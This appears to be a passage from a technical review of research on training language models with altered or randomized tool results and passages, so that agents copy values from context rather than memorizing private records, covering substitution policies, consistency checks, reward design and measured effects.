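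When Kim and colleagues altered 1% of the facts in the earlier paragraph and left the later paragraph as it was, copying gave the wrong answer in those cases, and the model gradually came to rely on recall instead. By the end of training, it used the context correctly for new people only 31.5% of the time, or 14.1% when 10% of the facts were altered. Giving some people many more documents than others raised these figures to 84.0% and 57.4%, because the model still needed the context for the rarer people.

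This is a serious concern for anyone who alters tool results. If the software changes the date in the database's reply but misses a place where the answer restates it, it creates the same kind of example, which a model can solve only by recall. Even the annotator used by Feldman and colleagues missed some facts. A pretrained model in a short fine-tuning run may tolerate more of these errors than a small model trained from scratch, but they would still push it toward recall.

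### Copying a value that the weights selected

A network can also mix the two strategies. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a network that copies its answer from the context but uses its weights to decide which answer to copy, a strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning.

They trained two-layer transformers on handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with a fixed label. An input had two characters with their labels, followed by a third character that belonged to the same class as one of the two. Copying the label of the matching character always worked, and so did remembering labels. They then used four tests to tell the strategies apart:

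| Test | What the context contains | Strategy that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | The matching character with a new label | Reading which label goes with which character |
| In-weights | Neither the matching character nor its label | Pure recall |
| Context-constrained | The correct label, attached to a different character | Recognizing the remembered label and copying it |
| Flip | Both characters, with their labels swapped | Following the swapped pairing |

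Early in training, the networks read the pairing from the context, but they later stopped. By the end, they scored 98.7% on the context-constrained test, where chance is 50%, and close to zero on the flip test. Their pure recall barely rose above chance. The networks had stored which label belonged to which character but could use that information only when the label was in the context to copy.

Suppose a database returns the birth dates of Kenny McRoy and his sister. A model using this strategy would pick 19/05/1998 because it remembers that date as Kenny's, and it would pick the same date even if the database listed it as his sister's. On ordinary trajectories, the model would appear to copy reliably. It might also fail to produce the date in a closed-book test, even though the association is stored in its weights.

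An even random draw removes the fixed association that this strategy needs, but a partial mixture does not. In the 80% mixture, a model could pick the remembered date whenever the reply contains it and otherwise copy the date given. Such a model could in principle reach zero loss and still hold the true date in its weights, so the 1.42 nats in the table penalize only pure recall.

Singh and colleagues trained networks on fully random labels, with new pairings in every context, so that only copying could solve the task. Surprisingly, networks trained from scratch learned very slowly. But when they reused the second layer of a network that had already learned the mixed strategy, copying developed quickly, because both strategies share the induction heads in that layer. A pretrained language model already has induction heads, so it should avoid most of the delay.

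The networks also kept copying labels from the context without random labels in training when the matching character in the context was the identical image, rather than another drawing from the same class. This held in a 12-layer model too. By analogy, a database reply that repeats the name exactly as the question gives it should favour copying, while a web page that refers to the person as "the singer" makes the match harder, so the model may rely more on memory.

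### Copying the right value

Training on random dates teaches a model to copy some date from the tool result, which is enough if every result contains only one. *Contrast Matters* examines how models learn to tell relevant material from irrelevant. It fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, database queries and semantic parsing. The context included worked examples, and the study varied how closely they resembled the task.

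Models trained with random examples learned to ignore the context, and when a highly relevant example did appear, they often did worse than models trained with no examples. Similar examples kept the models using the context but encouraged blind copying. To measure this, *Contrast Matters* attached the example answers to the wrong inputs and checked whether the model still copied one regardless of its input. The best results came from mixing three kinds of context: all random examples, all similar examples, and one similar example among random ones.

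These were examples of a skill, not looked-up facts, so the reasoning transfers but the proportions don't transfer directly. A reply that contains several people's birth dates, all altered, forces the model to find the right person before it copies a date. If the developer alters only the date that answers the question, the model might learn to pick the date that looks out of place.

Other kinds of context use seem to need separate training. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) gave 17 language models a small invented grammar in each prompt. One ending meant "big" and another meant "many", and the model had to combine them on a made-up word, although the prompt showed only the other combinations. Six models strongly preferred the wrong answer that came from copying the nearest example, and eight strongly preferred the correct one. Size didn't explain the split, since the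 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model combined the endings correctly.

A model learned to combine endings after further training on synthetic documents that defined the endings and then used them. Training on prompts that gave labels new meanings made models better at following new labels but did not change their performance on the grammar task. Yang and colleagues conclude that models carry over the kind of prompt use they practised in training. An agent that practises repeating random birth dates may therefore get no better at working out ages from them. To teach that, the training examples would have to include ages recalculated from each altered date.

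### What carries over to large models

The theorem about gradients and most of the evidence for gating and the mixed strategy come from networks with very few layers, trained on symbols or handwritten characters. The answer in these experiments is usually a single token that appears verbatim in the context, whereas an agent may reword a value or need ten tokens to write it. Kim and colleagues use invented biographies, which are closer to real text, and report similar dynamics in the pretraining of real language models.

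*Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) offers evidence from larger pretrained models. It first proves that a longer context can't raise the minimum information about a task that the weights must store to reach a given error, because a model can always ignore the extra context. The proof shows that a model could store less, but an experiment is needed to find out whether one does.

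One study fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about health, law, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight were about the question's field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when given helpful documents at test time, and worse when given none or misleading ones. During training, relevant documents also shifted the gradient from the feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with stored facts, to the attention layers, which use information from the context.

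We would expect this result if useful context reduces learning in the weights. However, the test questions were new, so the experiment measured how well the models answered without documents, not whether particular training facts had stayed out of the weights. The models may also have grown used to having documents, like the search models that did badly when they had to answer without searching.

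Unlike all the small networks, a pretrained model also knows many facts before the altered training begins. If Napoleon's birth date is randomized in tool results, memorizing it no longer reduces the training loss, but the model has already learned the real date from ordinary text. Once the model copies the random dates with high probability, the gradient on each of them is tiny, so fine-tuning probably leaves the old memory largely intact. Randomized results are therefore much more likely to keep new facts out of the weights than to remove old ones.

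## How to alter tool results without breaking the example

Altering a tool result removes the advantage of recalling the original value only if the rest of the trajectory matches the new one. The developer therefore has to find the values the model should copy, choose replacements, change every occurrence, recompute anything derived from those values, check the example, and decide how many altered examples to use.

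### Finding the values

Suppose a user asks whether a town can apply for a grant that requires at least 40,000 residents. The model queries a database, which returns a population of 48,213. The model calculates that the town is 8,213 above the minimum, opens an application form and tells the user that the town is eligible. The developer wants the model to learn this procedure without memorizing the population.

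The figure is easy to find in a database reply because a field name labels it, but finding it in ordinary prose requires more software. Longpre and colleagues used a named entity recognizer, which marks names, dates and numbers in text, and an entity linker, which matches them to entries in the public database Wikidata. They altered only the answers to questions, and only when the answer was a person, date, number, organization or location. Altering only answers would miss too much in an agent's trajectory. For example, the answer about the grant is "yes", and the population appears only in the steps before it.

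A passage can also contain the right value without implying that it is the answer. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) found many such passages in TriviaQA, where a retrieval system supplies the passages. Changing the value in one of them gives the model a target it can't derive from its context. They therefore also required the passage to share words with the question, and used a second model to judge whether it implied the answer. Even without any altered examples, this stricter filter raised one model's rate of following false passages from 20% to 33%.

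### Choosing a replacement

Longpre and colleagues tried several replacement policies and had annotators check the results. The annotators judged whether each replacement was grammatical in its passage, then highlighted the words that answered the question. An example counted as correct if the highlighted words matched the intended answer.

| Policy | Replacement for Saint Peter | Fluent | Correct |
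|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | None | 98% | 91% |
| Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Same type, from other answers in the data | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Same type, chosen by popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Different type | The United Nations | 16% | Not rated |

Each row covers only 80 to 100 examples, so differences of a few points mean little. The same-type swap is clearly less fluent than the original, and its correctness is nine points lower. That is good enough for training in bulk, but roughly one altered example in six has an answer that a human reader would not choose, compared with about one in eleven in the original data.

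In a same-type swap, every replacement is the true answer to some other question, so an altered answer doesn't stand out in the data as a whole. But five types are too few. The software treated "1000 sq metres" as a number and produced a passage about "1000 sq metres farmers". It also replaced "The Crazy Chicken", the meaning of the restaurant name El Pollo Loco, with "Chile". When the answer is a population, its type should include the unit and a plausible range.

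Choosing a replacement about as popular as the original removes another clue that a passage was altered. If an obscure name replaces a very famous one, the model might learn to recognize altered passages by how obscure the name is. Longpre and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views, and their software lets the user set upper and lower limits. Narrow limits leave fewer candidates, though, which makes the replacement easier to guess. Their popularity experiment used only people's names, which fit into most sentences, and this may also have contributed to the high ratings in the table.

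Longpre and colleagues included different-type swaps because they are useful for testing whether a model notices nonsense. They are a poor choice for training because a model could learn to copy from the context only when the value looks absurd and rely on memory otherwise. Using another name for the same entity is also unsuitable, because the fact stays true and the model can still memorize it.

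A language model can also write the false answer. Li and colleagues showed a T5 model several questions, each with a real and a fake answer, then asked it for a fake answer to a new question. They discarded fake answers that were too long or too similar to the real ones, and used the remaining fake answers in place of the real ones throughout the passages. One altered passage moved the Warsaw Pact's last meeting from Hungary to Russia. Such answers fit their context well, but the model will probably favour a few obvious ones. A developer could ask for many candidates and use them equally often.

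Another option is to invent the people and places. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) changed the dates and renamed the entities in a network of 161,000 Wikidata facts, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale. The new names had to stay consistent, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale, and a city named after a person kept that connection. The dataset is for testing models, but a developer could train on similar data. Any invented facts the model memorized would be useless, and they wouldn't contradict anything true. However, a model that has never heard of Caleb Ardent gets no practice in following a tool result that contradicts its memory.

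A further step is to replace names with anonymous placeholders. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made about a million questions from news articles and their bullet-point summaries by deleting one name from each summary point. A model could often guess the missing word without reading the article. For the headline "Could Saccharin help beat X?", the obvious guess is cancer. To prevent this, the team used software to find every expression that referred to the same entity, replaced them all with a marker such as "ent212", and shuffled the markers each time an example was loaded.

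The shuffling is an early form of randomized result. A model can't memorize the answer as a fixed string, and the change takes almost no extra work because only the labels are different. But a model can still use shortcuts such as guessing the most frequently mentioned entity, which was the correct answer 30.5% of the time in the CNN articles. Placeholders also hide useful information, such as whether a name belongs to a person or a city, and a model doesn't practice copying long names or dates from them.

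Most of these policies also work if new replacement values are drawn on every pass through the data. For private records, the best default seems to be drawing new values of the same type and unit on each pass. These values read naturally and are hard to predict, and the model still practises copying the kind of value it will handle in use.

### Changing one population figure

In this example, the draw gives the town a population of 31,870. The database also returns the total population of its county, which has two other towns with 39,402 and 32,885 residents. The table compares a plain find-and-replace with a full revision.

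| Part of the trajectory | Original | Find-and-replace | Full revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population in the tool result | 48,213 | 31,870 | 31,870 |
| County total in the tool result | 120,500 | 120,500 | 104,157 |
| Rounded figure in the reasoning | About 48,000 | About 48,000 | About 32,000 |
| Comparison with the minimum | 8,213 above | 8,213 above | 8,130 below |
| Next tool call | Opens the form with 48213 | Opens the form with 48213 | Searches for another grant |
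| Answer | Eligible | Eligible | Not eligible |

Find-and-replace makes the tool result false but leaves nearly everything else unchanged. It misses the number in the form because that copy has no comma. It also leaves the county total at 120,500, so a model could subtract the other two towns' populations and recover the true one. Worst of all, the model must now predict "eligible" after reading a population below the minimum. Like the mismatched paragraphs of Kim and colleagues, such an example trains the model to ignore its context.

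The user's question can also contain the original value. A user might write, "We have 48,213 residents. Can we apply?" If the developer alters the tool result but leaves that number in place, the context contains two conflicting populations. If the developer changes the number to match the tool result, the model can copy it from the question without calling the tool. The better fix is to remove the number from the question, along with any hints at it, such as a remark that the town has "just passed the 40,000 mark".

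Errors involving units are harder to notice. A search for the string 48,213 will miss a tool result that gives the population as 48.2 thousand, and another that gives 778 residents per square kilometre. The density has to fall in proportion to the population, to about 514. Aliases cause a similar problem for names, because a passage may use a full name once and a nickname afterwards.

A substitution can also change text that should stay the same. In one example from Longpre and colleagues, the passage was about the Jordan River and the correct answer to the question was the country of Jordan. The software apparently matched the answer to the basketball player Michael Jordan instead, and inserted his nickname, "His Airness". It also replaced "Jordan" in the river's name, so the passage described "The His Airness River".

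The range of the new values also affects whether the model can memorize the conclusion. If the developer changes the population by at most 5%, it stays between about 45,800 and 50,600, and the town is always eligible. The model can't memorize the exact number, but it can easily memorize that the town is eligible. If the developer always picks a number on the other side of the minimum, the town is never eligible, which is just as easy to memorize.

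Drawing the number uniformly from 20,000 to 60,000 avoids both patterns, since about half the values are above the minimum. A model that recalls the number instead of copying it can then get its loss no lower than ln 40,001, or about 10.6 nats. For the yes-or-no conclusion, that lowest loss is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however widely the number varies. Training therefore penalizes recall less on the conclusion than on the number, but it no longer favors the true conclusion over the false one.

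Rewriting the trajectory by hand for every draw would take too much work. A developer could instead store it as a template, with a slot for the population, formulas for the figures that depend on it, and separate endings for eligible and ineligible towns. A program can then fill in the template to produce a new example on every pass.

### Starting from the facts

Changing the facts before writing the text is a safer way to keep a complicated example consistent. Gu and colleagues renamed their entities, then had a language model write documents from the renamed facts. They produced the matching real-world documents by putting the original names back, so both versions have the same sentences apart from the names.

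*Factored Agents* (Roth, Hidey and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to tool use. Given a tool's description, a model wrote Python code that set up a fictional state of the world, which could include random dates. The model then wrote a conversation consistent with this state, described the required tool call in plain language, and converted the description into a structured call. This process produced 11,241 examples for 30 airline and retail tools. Because the data starts from known values, a program can look up the correct answer without extracting it from the prose.

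Starting from the facts matters more as the number of tool calls grows. If the developer changes the director's name in the earlier search for a film director's birthplace, the second query must also use the new name, and the database may not contain that person. If the new name belongs to a real director, the database may return that person's true birthplace, which the model could then memorize. The developer should change the linked records together.

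Consistency is harder to maintain in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own tool calls during training, so nobody can edit the results in advance. A simulated tool should pick the town's altered population once, at the start of an attempt, and keep it until the end. If the model queries the tool again, or searches for all towns with more than 40,000 residents, the result has to agree with that number. The simplest way to ensure this is to alter a temporary copy of the database and have every tool read from it.

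Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a similar sandbox, but with fixed random values. They took public data on places in Beijing and replaced every place name with a random string and every phone number with a made-up one. Twelve tools used the same data, so a model could look up a name by phone number and then look up the coordinates by that name. The training and test databases contained different places, so a model could not answer test questions by remembering training records.

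Live web search is much harder to alter because the software controls only what the model sees, and another page may contradict the altered result by saying the town has "nearly 50,000 people". A developer can save a fixed set of pages and revise them together, but the model will then train on a smaller and tidier web than the one it will use.

### Checking the result

A program should first search the whole example for the old value in every likely format, then recalculate the answer from the altered record. These checks take little enough compute to run on every draw, but they won't catch a sentence that implies the old value without stating it.

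A language model can check an example for true facts left over after the alteration. Roth and colleagues kept an example only if a model judged the structured tool call to be faithful to the conversation and the plain-language request. If every candidate failed at any stage, they produced no example. However, a judge model has also memorized facts in training, and may accept a leftover true fact because it looks correct. It needs the altered record beside the text and an instruction to compare the two.

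Another useful test is to run a model on the example with and without the tool result. The model should be able to reach the altered answer with the result and do no better than guessing without it. If it succeeds without the result, the question or some other part of the text probably reveals the answer.

People should also read a sample of the altered examples. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, inspected 100 of the placeholder questions from Hermann and colleagues. In 8 of them, the software made a serious mistake about which expressions referred to the same entity. In one of these, a fraternity had different markers in the article and the question, so no reader could connect them. Another 17 were ambiguous or too hard for a person to answer with confidence. A quarter of the sample was therefore unsuitable, although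 some of those questions may have been difficult before the software replaced the names.

### Setting the mixture

Longpre and colleagues kept their original training set and added an altered copy of every example whose retrieved passage contained the answer. The added copies came to 25% of the original set, or 20% of the combined data. Training on the combined data made models much less likely to give a memorized answer instead of the one in the passage. However, this mixture is poorly suited to preventing leakage, because each altered question also appears with its true answer.

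To keep a model from memorizing a value, the developer should randomize it in every example that contains it. Other facts can stay unchanged, so most of the training data may remain true. For instance, a town's population could change on each pass while its name and region stay the same.

The data also needs tool results that don't answer the question. Li and colleagues combined relevant, altered, irrelevant and empty contexts. When the context was irrelevant or empty, the target was the original model's answer from memory, true or not. This target suits leakage prevention because it doesn't require the model to learn a new fact. Models trained with fewer altered examples followed false passages less often, and those trained with fewer irrelevant examples were more easily misled by unrelated text. The two kinds of example seem to teach separate habits, so adding more of one won't make up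 for a lack of the other.

Loss masking should stay on for the tool results themselves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training after pretraining, warns that a model trained to predict tool results learns to invent them instead of calling the tool. Randomizing the results would make this worse, because the model would be trained to guess numbers it can't know.

### Scoring the altered answer

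In reinforcement learning, the answer key has to change with the tool result. If the tool returns 31,870 but "eligible" is still the rewarded answer, a model that reads the result correctly gets no reward, while one that ignores it and uses the true population from memory gets full reward. Training would then strengthen the habit of answering from memory, which the developer wants to remove.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10,000 synthetic questions, some with altered contexts. They took facts from Wikidata, replaced the last part of some with a similar but incorrect entity, and had GPT-4o write a question and passage to match each fact. The replacement entity was also the answer key, so a program could award one point for an exact match and zero for anything else.

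In early experiments with this reward alone, models began to copy short spans from the passage and lost the ability to write longer answers. Si and colleagues therefore asked the model for some reasoning, a long answer and a short answer. They kept the exact-match point for the short answer and added a point for the correct format. To score the long answer, they replaced the original passage with it and awarded a point if the model could still produce the correct short answer.

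Altered facts make that last test stricter. The model might pass by remembering a true fact even when the long answer is useless, but it can hardly know an altered fact from memory, so the long answer must contain the necessary information. The test checks only that one fact, so it can still miss other errors in the long answer.

The grant question needs extra care because it has only two possible answers. Lv and colleagues used a reward of 0.8 times accuracy plus 0.2 times format. If half the drawn populations are above 40,000, a model that always answers "eligible" in the correct format earns 0.6 on average, while a model that reads the figure earns 1.0. Requiring the answer to also state the population would reduce the first model's reward to about 0.2.

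Both papers train with GRPO, a method that generates several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It makes sense to use one altered value for the whole group and draw another for the next group. If each response had its own value, an answer of "eligible" that ignored the tool result could score above average just because its value happened to be above the minimum.

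### When the tool's name never changes

A model can also memorize tools. Lv and colleagues tested this by training two agents from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one by supervised fine-tuning on 6,050 worked examples and the other by reinforcement learning. They then replaced one tool's name with a random identifier such as "Tool_a2fb" on 880 test tasks and left its description unchanged. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent answered correctly at the end of training.

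| Tool with a random name | Supervised agent | Reinforcement-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Distance calculator | 60.2 | 87.8 |
| Coordinate search | 68.4 | 91.0 |
| Adult ticket price | 66.8 | 79.2 |

The supervised agent lost 14 to 22 points. The reinforcement-trained agent lost almost nothing on the coordinate search, but it lost 12 points on the ticket price, where it was only slightly more robust than the supervised agent. Lv and colleagues conclude that supervised agents depend on memorized names and that reinforcement learning encourages agents to read descriptions.

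That is plausible, but the two methods differed in other ways. The supervised run used a learning rate 30 times as high, so it may have changed the model more. The paper also describes robustness as declining with further training, but this test doesn't clearly support that. With the distance calculator renamed, the supervised agent's accuracy rose from 44.9% after 200 steps to 60.2% after 800, and it kept a slightly larger share of its normal accuracy.

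Both agents had trained on random place names, yet the supervised agent still depended heavily on the names of its tools. Randomizing the values in a tool result evidently doesn't stop a model from memorizing what stays constant around them. A model could also memorize the 40,000 minimum in the grant example for the same reason. If the model should read that rule from a document, the developer has to vary it as well.

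Tool names can vary between examples if the documentation and every call use the same new name. Lv and colleagues similarly reworded tool names and descriptions in their training data. In their harder test, a tool kept its familiar name but its new description forbade the old use. The ordinary supervised agent lost about 50% of its normal accuracy, while an agent trained with the rewordings lost 15%. Adding examples of tool errors and impossible tasks reduced the loss to 4%. Altering 30% of the training data worked better than altering 20% or 40%, but this result comes from one model, and the changes did not include randomized values.

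### Prereq-Tune

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method, Prereq-Tune, which uses made-up facts to separate the skill from the knowledge inside the model. It relies on LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove.

The developer first trains a knowledge adapter K on the facts the task will require. The developer then freezes K and trains a skill adapter S on the task itself, using the combined weights θ + K + S, where θ is the original model's weights. After training, the developer removes K and runs the model with θ + S.

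The order matters because K already gives the right facts a high probability by the time S begins training, so S can reduce the loss only slightly by storing them. Like a tool result in the context, K supplies the fact so that the part of the model the developer wants to keep can learn what to do with it.

Liu and colleagues strengthened the effect by giving the same invented people several sets of facts. One knowledge adapter might contain only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only her birthplace. The request to write her biography is the same for both, but the correct biography differs. A single memorized answer can't be correct for both, so the skill adapter has to use whichever knowledge adapter is attached. The people must be invented because removing an adapter doesn't remove facts already stored in the original model.

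To make the data, they had GPT-4 write biographies of invented people, discarded those of people whose names appeared in Wikipedia, and split the rest into single statements. They sampled different subsets of the statements, reworded each statement several times, and had GPT-4 write a biography from each subset.

They then compared models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table gives the percentage of correct claims in biographies and medical summaries, and of correct answers to short questions.

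| Training | Biographies | Medical summaries | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on real data | 32.7 | 69.9 | 46.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with invented data | 15.4 | 64.4 | 45.0 |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3 | 74.4 | 47.9 |

On the two writing tasks, Prereq-Tune used only invented training data and still did better than ordinary fine-tuning on real data. Without the knowledge adapter, the same invented data made the model much worse. The gain on short questions is small, and that version used a mix of real and invented facts. Prereq-Tune also produced shorter biographies, averaging 16.0 claims compared with 20.8, and shorter biographies tend to be more accurate. Liu and colleagues checked the effect of length by training models to write at several lengths, and Prereq-Tune remained the most accurate.

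Another experiment tested whether the skill adapter used the knowledge adapter. It used two new knowledge adapters, trained on contradictory facts about people the skill adapter had never seen. One was trained to identify Mira Telka as an astrophysicist and the other as an architect. The model's answers matched the attached adapter's facts about 95% of the time. With neither attached, the model did no better than one that had never encountered the invented people.

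They also removed the knowledge adapter and then asked the model about the invented facts it had been trained on. The table includes the share of names from the invented biographies that each model reproduced.

| Model | Correct answers to short questions | Names reproduced in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with invented data | 58.0% | 32.6% |
| Skill adapter without the knowledge adapter | 4.0% | 10.8% |
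| Ordinary fine-tuning on real data only | 3.9% | 10.3% |

The skill adapter scores only slightly above the last row, which shows how well a model can guess without having seen the facts. This is direct evidence that a model can train on answers full of specific facts and retain almost none of them in a form it can state.

These experiments didn't involve tools, and the model learned to use facts stored in its weights instead of reading them from its context. A developer could still try the method on agent trajectories by training a knowledge adapter on the database records, training a skill adapter on the trajectories, and then deleting the knowledge adapter. This might help when an old tool result has dropped out of the context, since the knowledge adapter would still supply the missing value during training. But the knowledge adapter would contain every private record, so the developer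 would have to protect it as carefully as the database until it was deleted.

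## Whether altered training makes models follow the context

Training on altered passages makes question-answering models much more likely to follow the passage they are given. Researchers have shown this with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, on models from the early T5 family to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The gains are smaller on real search results, where supervised fine-tuning and preference training have made some models worse. Other experiments have produced much of the same effect without using false passages.

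### The memorization ratio

The usual measure comes from Longpre and colleagues. They take questions that a model answers correctly from the original passage, change the answer in the passage, and ask again. If pₒ is the share of responses that give the original answer and pₛ is the share that give the substitute, the memorization ratio is

M_R = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Suppose a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times, and something else 30 times. Its ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%. A model that never gives the original answer has a ratio of zero.

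The 30 other responses don't affect the ratio, although most of them are mistakes. Longpre and colleagues inspected 40 such responses. In 19, the answer appeared nowhere in the passage. In another five, the model gave part of the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", which strict scoring rejected. A model can therefore have a low ratio and still often misread the passage. Models that could only select words from the passage had a ratio near zero, but they gave some other answer at least 15% of the time, and 27% on news articles.

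The ratio also doesn't show what the weights hold, because a model may know the original answer and not give it.

### The first altered training set

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia passages. A retrieval system chose one passage for each training question, and the passage did not always contain the answer. When the answer in a passage was replaced with a different one, these models rarely gave the replacement more than half the time. A model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the memorized answer in up to 75% of cases.

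The table shows the effect of adding altered copies to the Natural Questions training data. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, measured here on unaltered passages.

| Test questions | Memorization ratio, before | Memorization ratio, after | Exact match, before | Exact match, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| New, but with answers that occur in training | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
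| New, with unseen answers | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

The ratio fell to nearly zero in every case, and the model also became better at reading true passages when the answers were new to it. Exact match fell only on the training questions (the paper reports a drop of 5.0 points, but its figures differ by 6.0). We would expect this drop if the first model had answered some of those questions from memory and the second had to read the passages. This is slight evidence that the second model memorized fewer answers in training, but only a closed-book test could confirm it.

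Model size and retrieval quality also affect how often models ignore the passage. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the memorization ratio on training questions rose from below 15% to at least 50%. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on lower-ranked search results, which contain the answer less often, and the ratio rose as the results got worse. Training on passages that reliably contained the answer brought the ratio close to zero. This fits the argument in *RARE* that a model has to memorize an answer when its source is missing.

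### Two answers to every question

A model might follow the passage only because it has lost its own knowledge. In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could follow the passage without losing its knowledge. They trained it to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. The table shows their four versions of a question about which country borders both Belarus and Romania.

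| Passage | Target answer from the passage | Target answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original, about Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Altered to say Brazil | Brazil | Ukraine |
| None | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| On an unrelated subject | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

They used the 11-billion-parameter T5 and the same-type swaps of Longpre and colleagues. To see what each kind of example contributed, they also trained versions of the model that gave only the passage's answer. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. For an unrelated passage, the correct response is "unanswerable".

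| Training examples | Original passages | Altered passages | Unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 79.34 | 66.81 | Not tested |
| Original and altered | 80.73 | 79.63 | Not tested |
| Original and unanswerable | 80.81 | 69.30 | 27.69 |
| All of these | 78.32 | 84.98 | 99.34 |

Altered examples added almost 13 points on altered passages, and unanswerable examples added another 5. The last column is more surprising because the model trained without altered examples usually answered questions with unrelated passages, even though both models had trained on such questions. Aharoni and colleagues examined the two-answer version of that model and found that it often put its remembered answer in the slot for the passage's answer. Altered examples seem to have taught the model to check the passage first.

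The two-answer model trained on all four versions did equally well on altered passages, at 84.91%. With no passage, its answer from memory was correct 31.14% of the time, compared with 27.69% for a model trained only to answer from memory. A model can therefore learn to follow the passage and still keep its parametric knowledge.

The gain of about 3.5 points is weaker evidence of better recall, though, because it came from questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data. On questions whose answers had not appeared there, the two-answer model scored 7.40% and the memory-only model 9.76%.

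Altered passages also contained clues to the true answer. The model's answer from memory was correct 44.69% of the time when it saw an altered passage, well above its score with no passage. For example, a passage that names Brazil but lists Poland, Slovakia, Hungary and Moldova as its neighbours still suggests Ukraine. A tool result with a single altered field could help a model recall the true value in the same way.

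This design would be a poor choice for private records. In three of the four versions, the model has to write "Ukraine" when the word isn't in its context, which directly trains it to recall facts from memory. The single-answer versions avoid this problem because every value in their targets appears in the passage.

### Did the false answers stick?

Li and colleagues trained models on their mixture of contexts, a method they call knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), and measured two abilities. Controllability is how often a model gives the altered answer to questions that all their pretrained models could answer from memory. Robustness is how often it avoids taking an answer from a passage that is on topic but doesn't answer the question.

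In PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, controllability was 24 times as high after KAFT as after ordinary fine-tuning. The ratio is this large mostly because controllability was very low after ordinary fine-tuning. Controllability can't exceed 100%, so the ordinarily fine-tuned model must have followed at most about 4% of the altered passages. KAFT also made robustness 6 times as high as it was after ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.6 times as high as before any fine-tuning.

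Li and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized the false answers, an unwanted side effect of the training. They asked the models the altered training questions without a passage and counted how often the response matched the false answer.

| False answers given | T5 XL | T5 XXL | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 6.6% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
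| After KAFT | 7.2% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The rates are above zero before fine-tuning because another model wrote the false answers to be plausible, and models sometimes make plausible mistakes. KAFT raised the rates by at most 1.1 points. So a model can train on false answers as targets, with the source in its context, and afterwards give almost none of them from memory.

The training data may have made this easier, because the targets for questions without passages were the pretrained model's own answers. Training on those examples would have counteracted any false answer the model had started to memorize. The check also covered only the false values, so it doesn't show whether the model memorized the true values in the unaltered passages.

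### Cleaner passages instead of false ones

Some of KAFT's gain came from removing noise in ordinary question-answering data. In such data, the target is the correct answer even when the passage doesn't support it, which teaches a model that it can ignore the passage. The table shows controllability as Li and colleagues removed increasing amounts of this noise, without using any altered passages.

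| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer as the target for every passage | 15% | 37% |
| Model's own answer as the target if the passage lacks the correct one | 20% | 51% |
| The same, with a stricter test of whether the passage supports the answer | 33% | 54% |
| The same, without TriviaQA | 52% | 69% |

TriviaQA was the noisiest part of the data. Both models did best on the test, which used altered TriviaQA passages, when they had not trained on TriviaQA at all. Removing it also changed the mix of questions, which may account for some of the last improvement.

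Training only on clean passages isn't always enough to make a model follow the context. The first model in the DisentQA comparison trained only on passages that annotators marked as containing the answer, and it still got a third of the altered passages wrong. Li and colleagues attribute most of KAFT's total gain in controllability to the altered examples.

Another way to improve reading without false statements is to mark the training examples whose answers depend on the context. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that such examples are rare in three data sets for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. It proposes that models learn to give the user's text too little weight because of this imbalance. Adding an indicator to the context-dependent examples improved performance on reading tasks.

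These methods may be enough for a developer who only wants a model to read its sources. They don't address leakage, because a clean passage still pairs the question with its true answer, and memorizing that answer can lower the loss a little.

### Preference pairs

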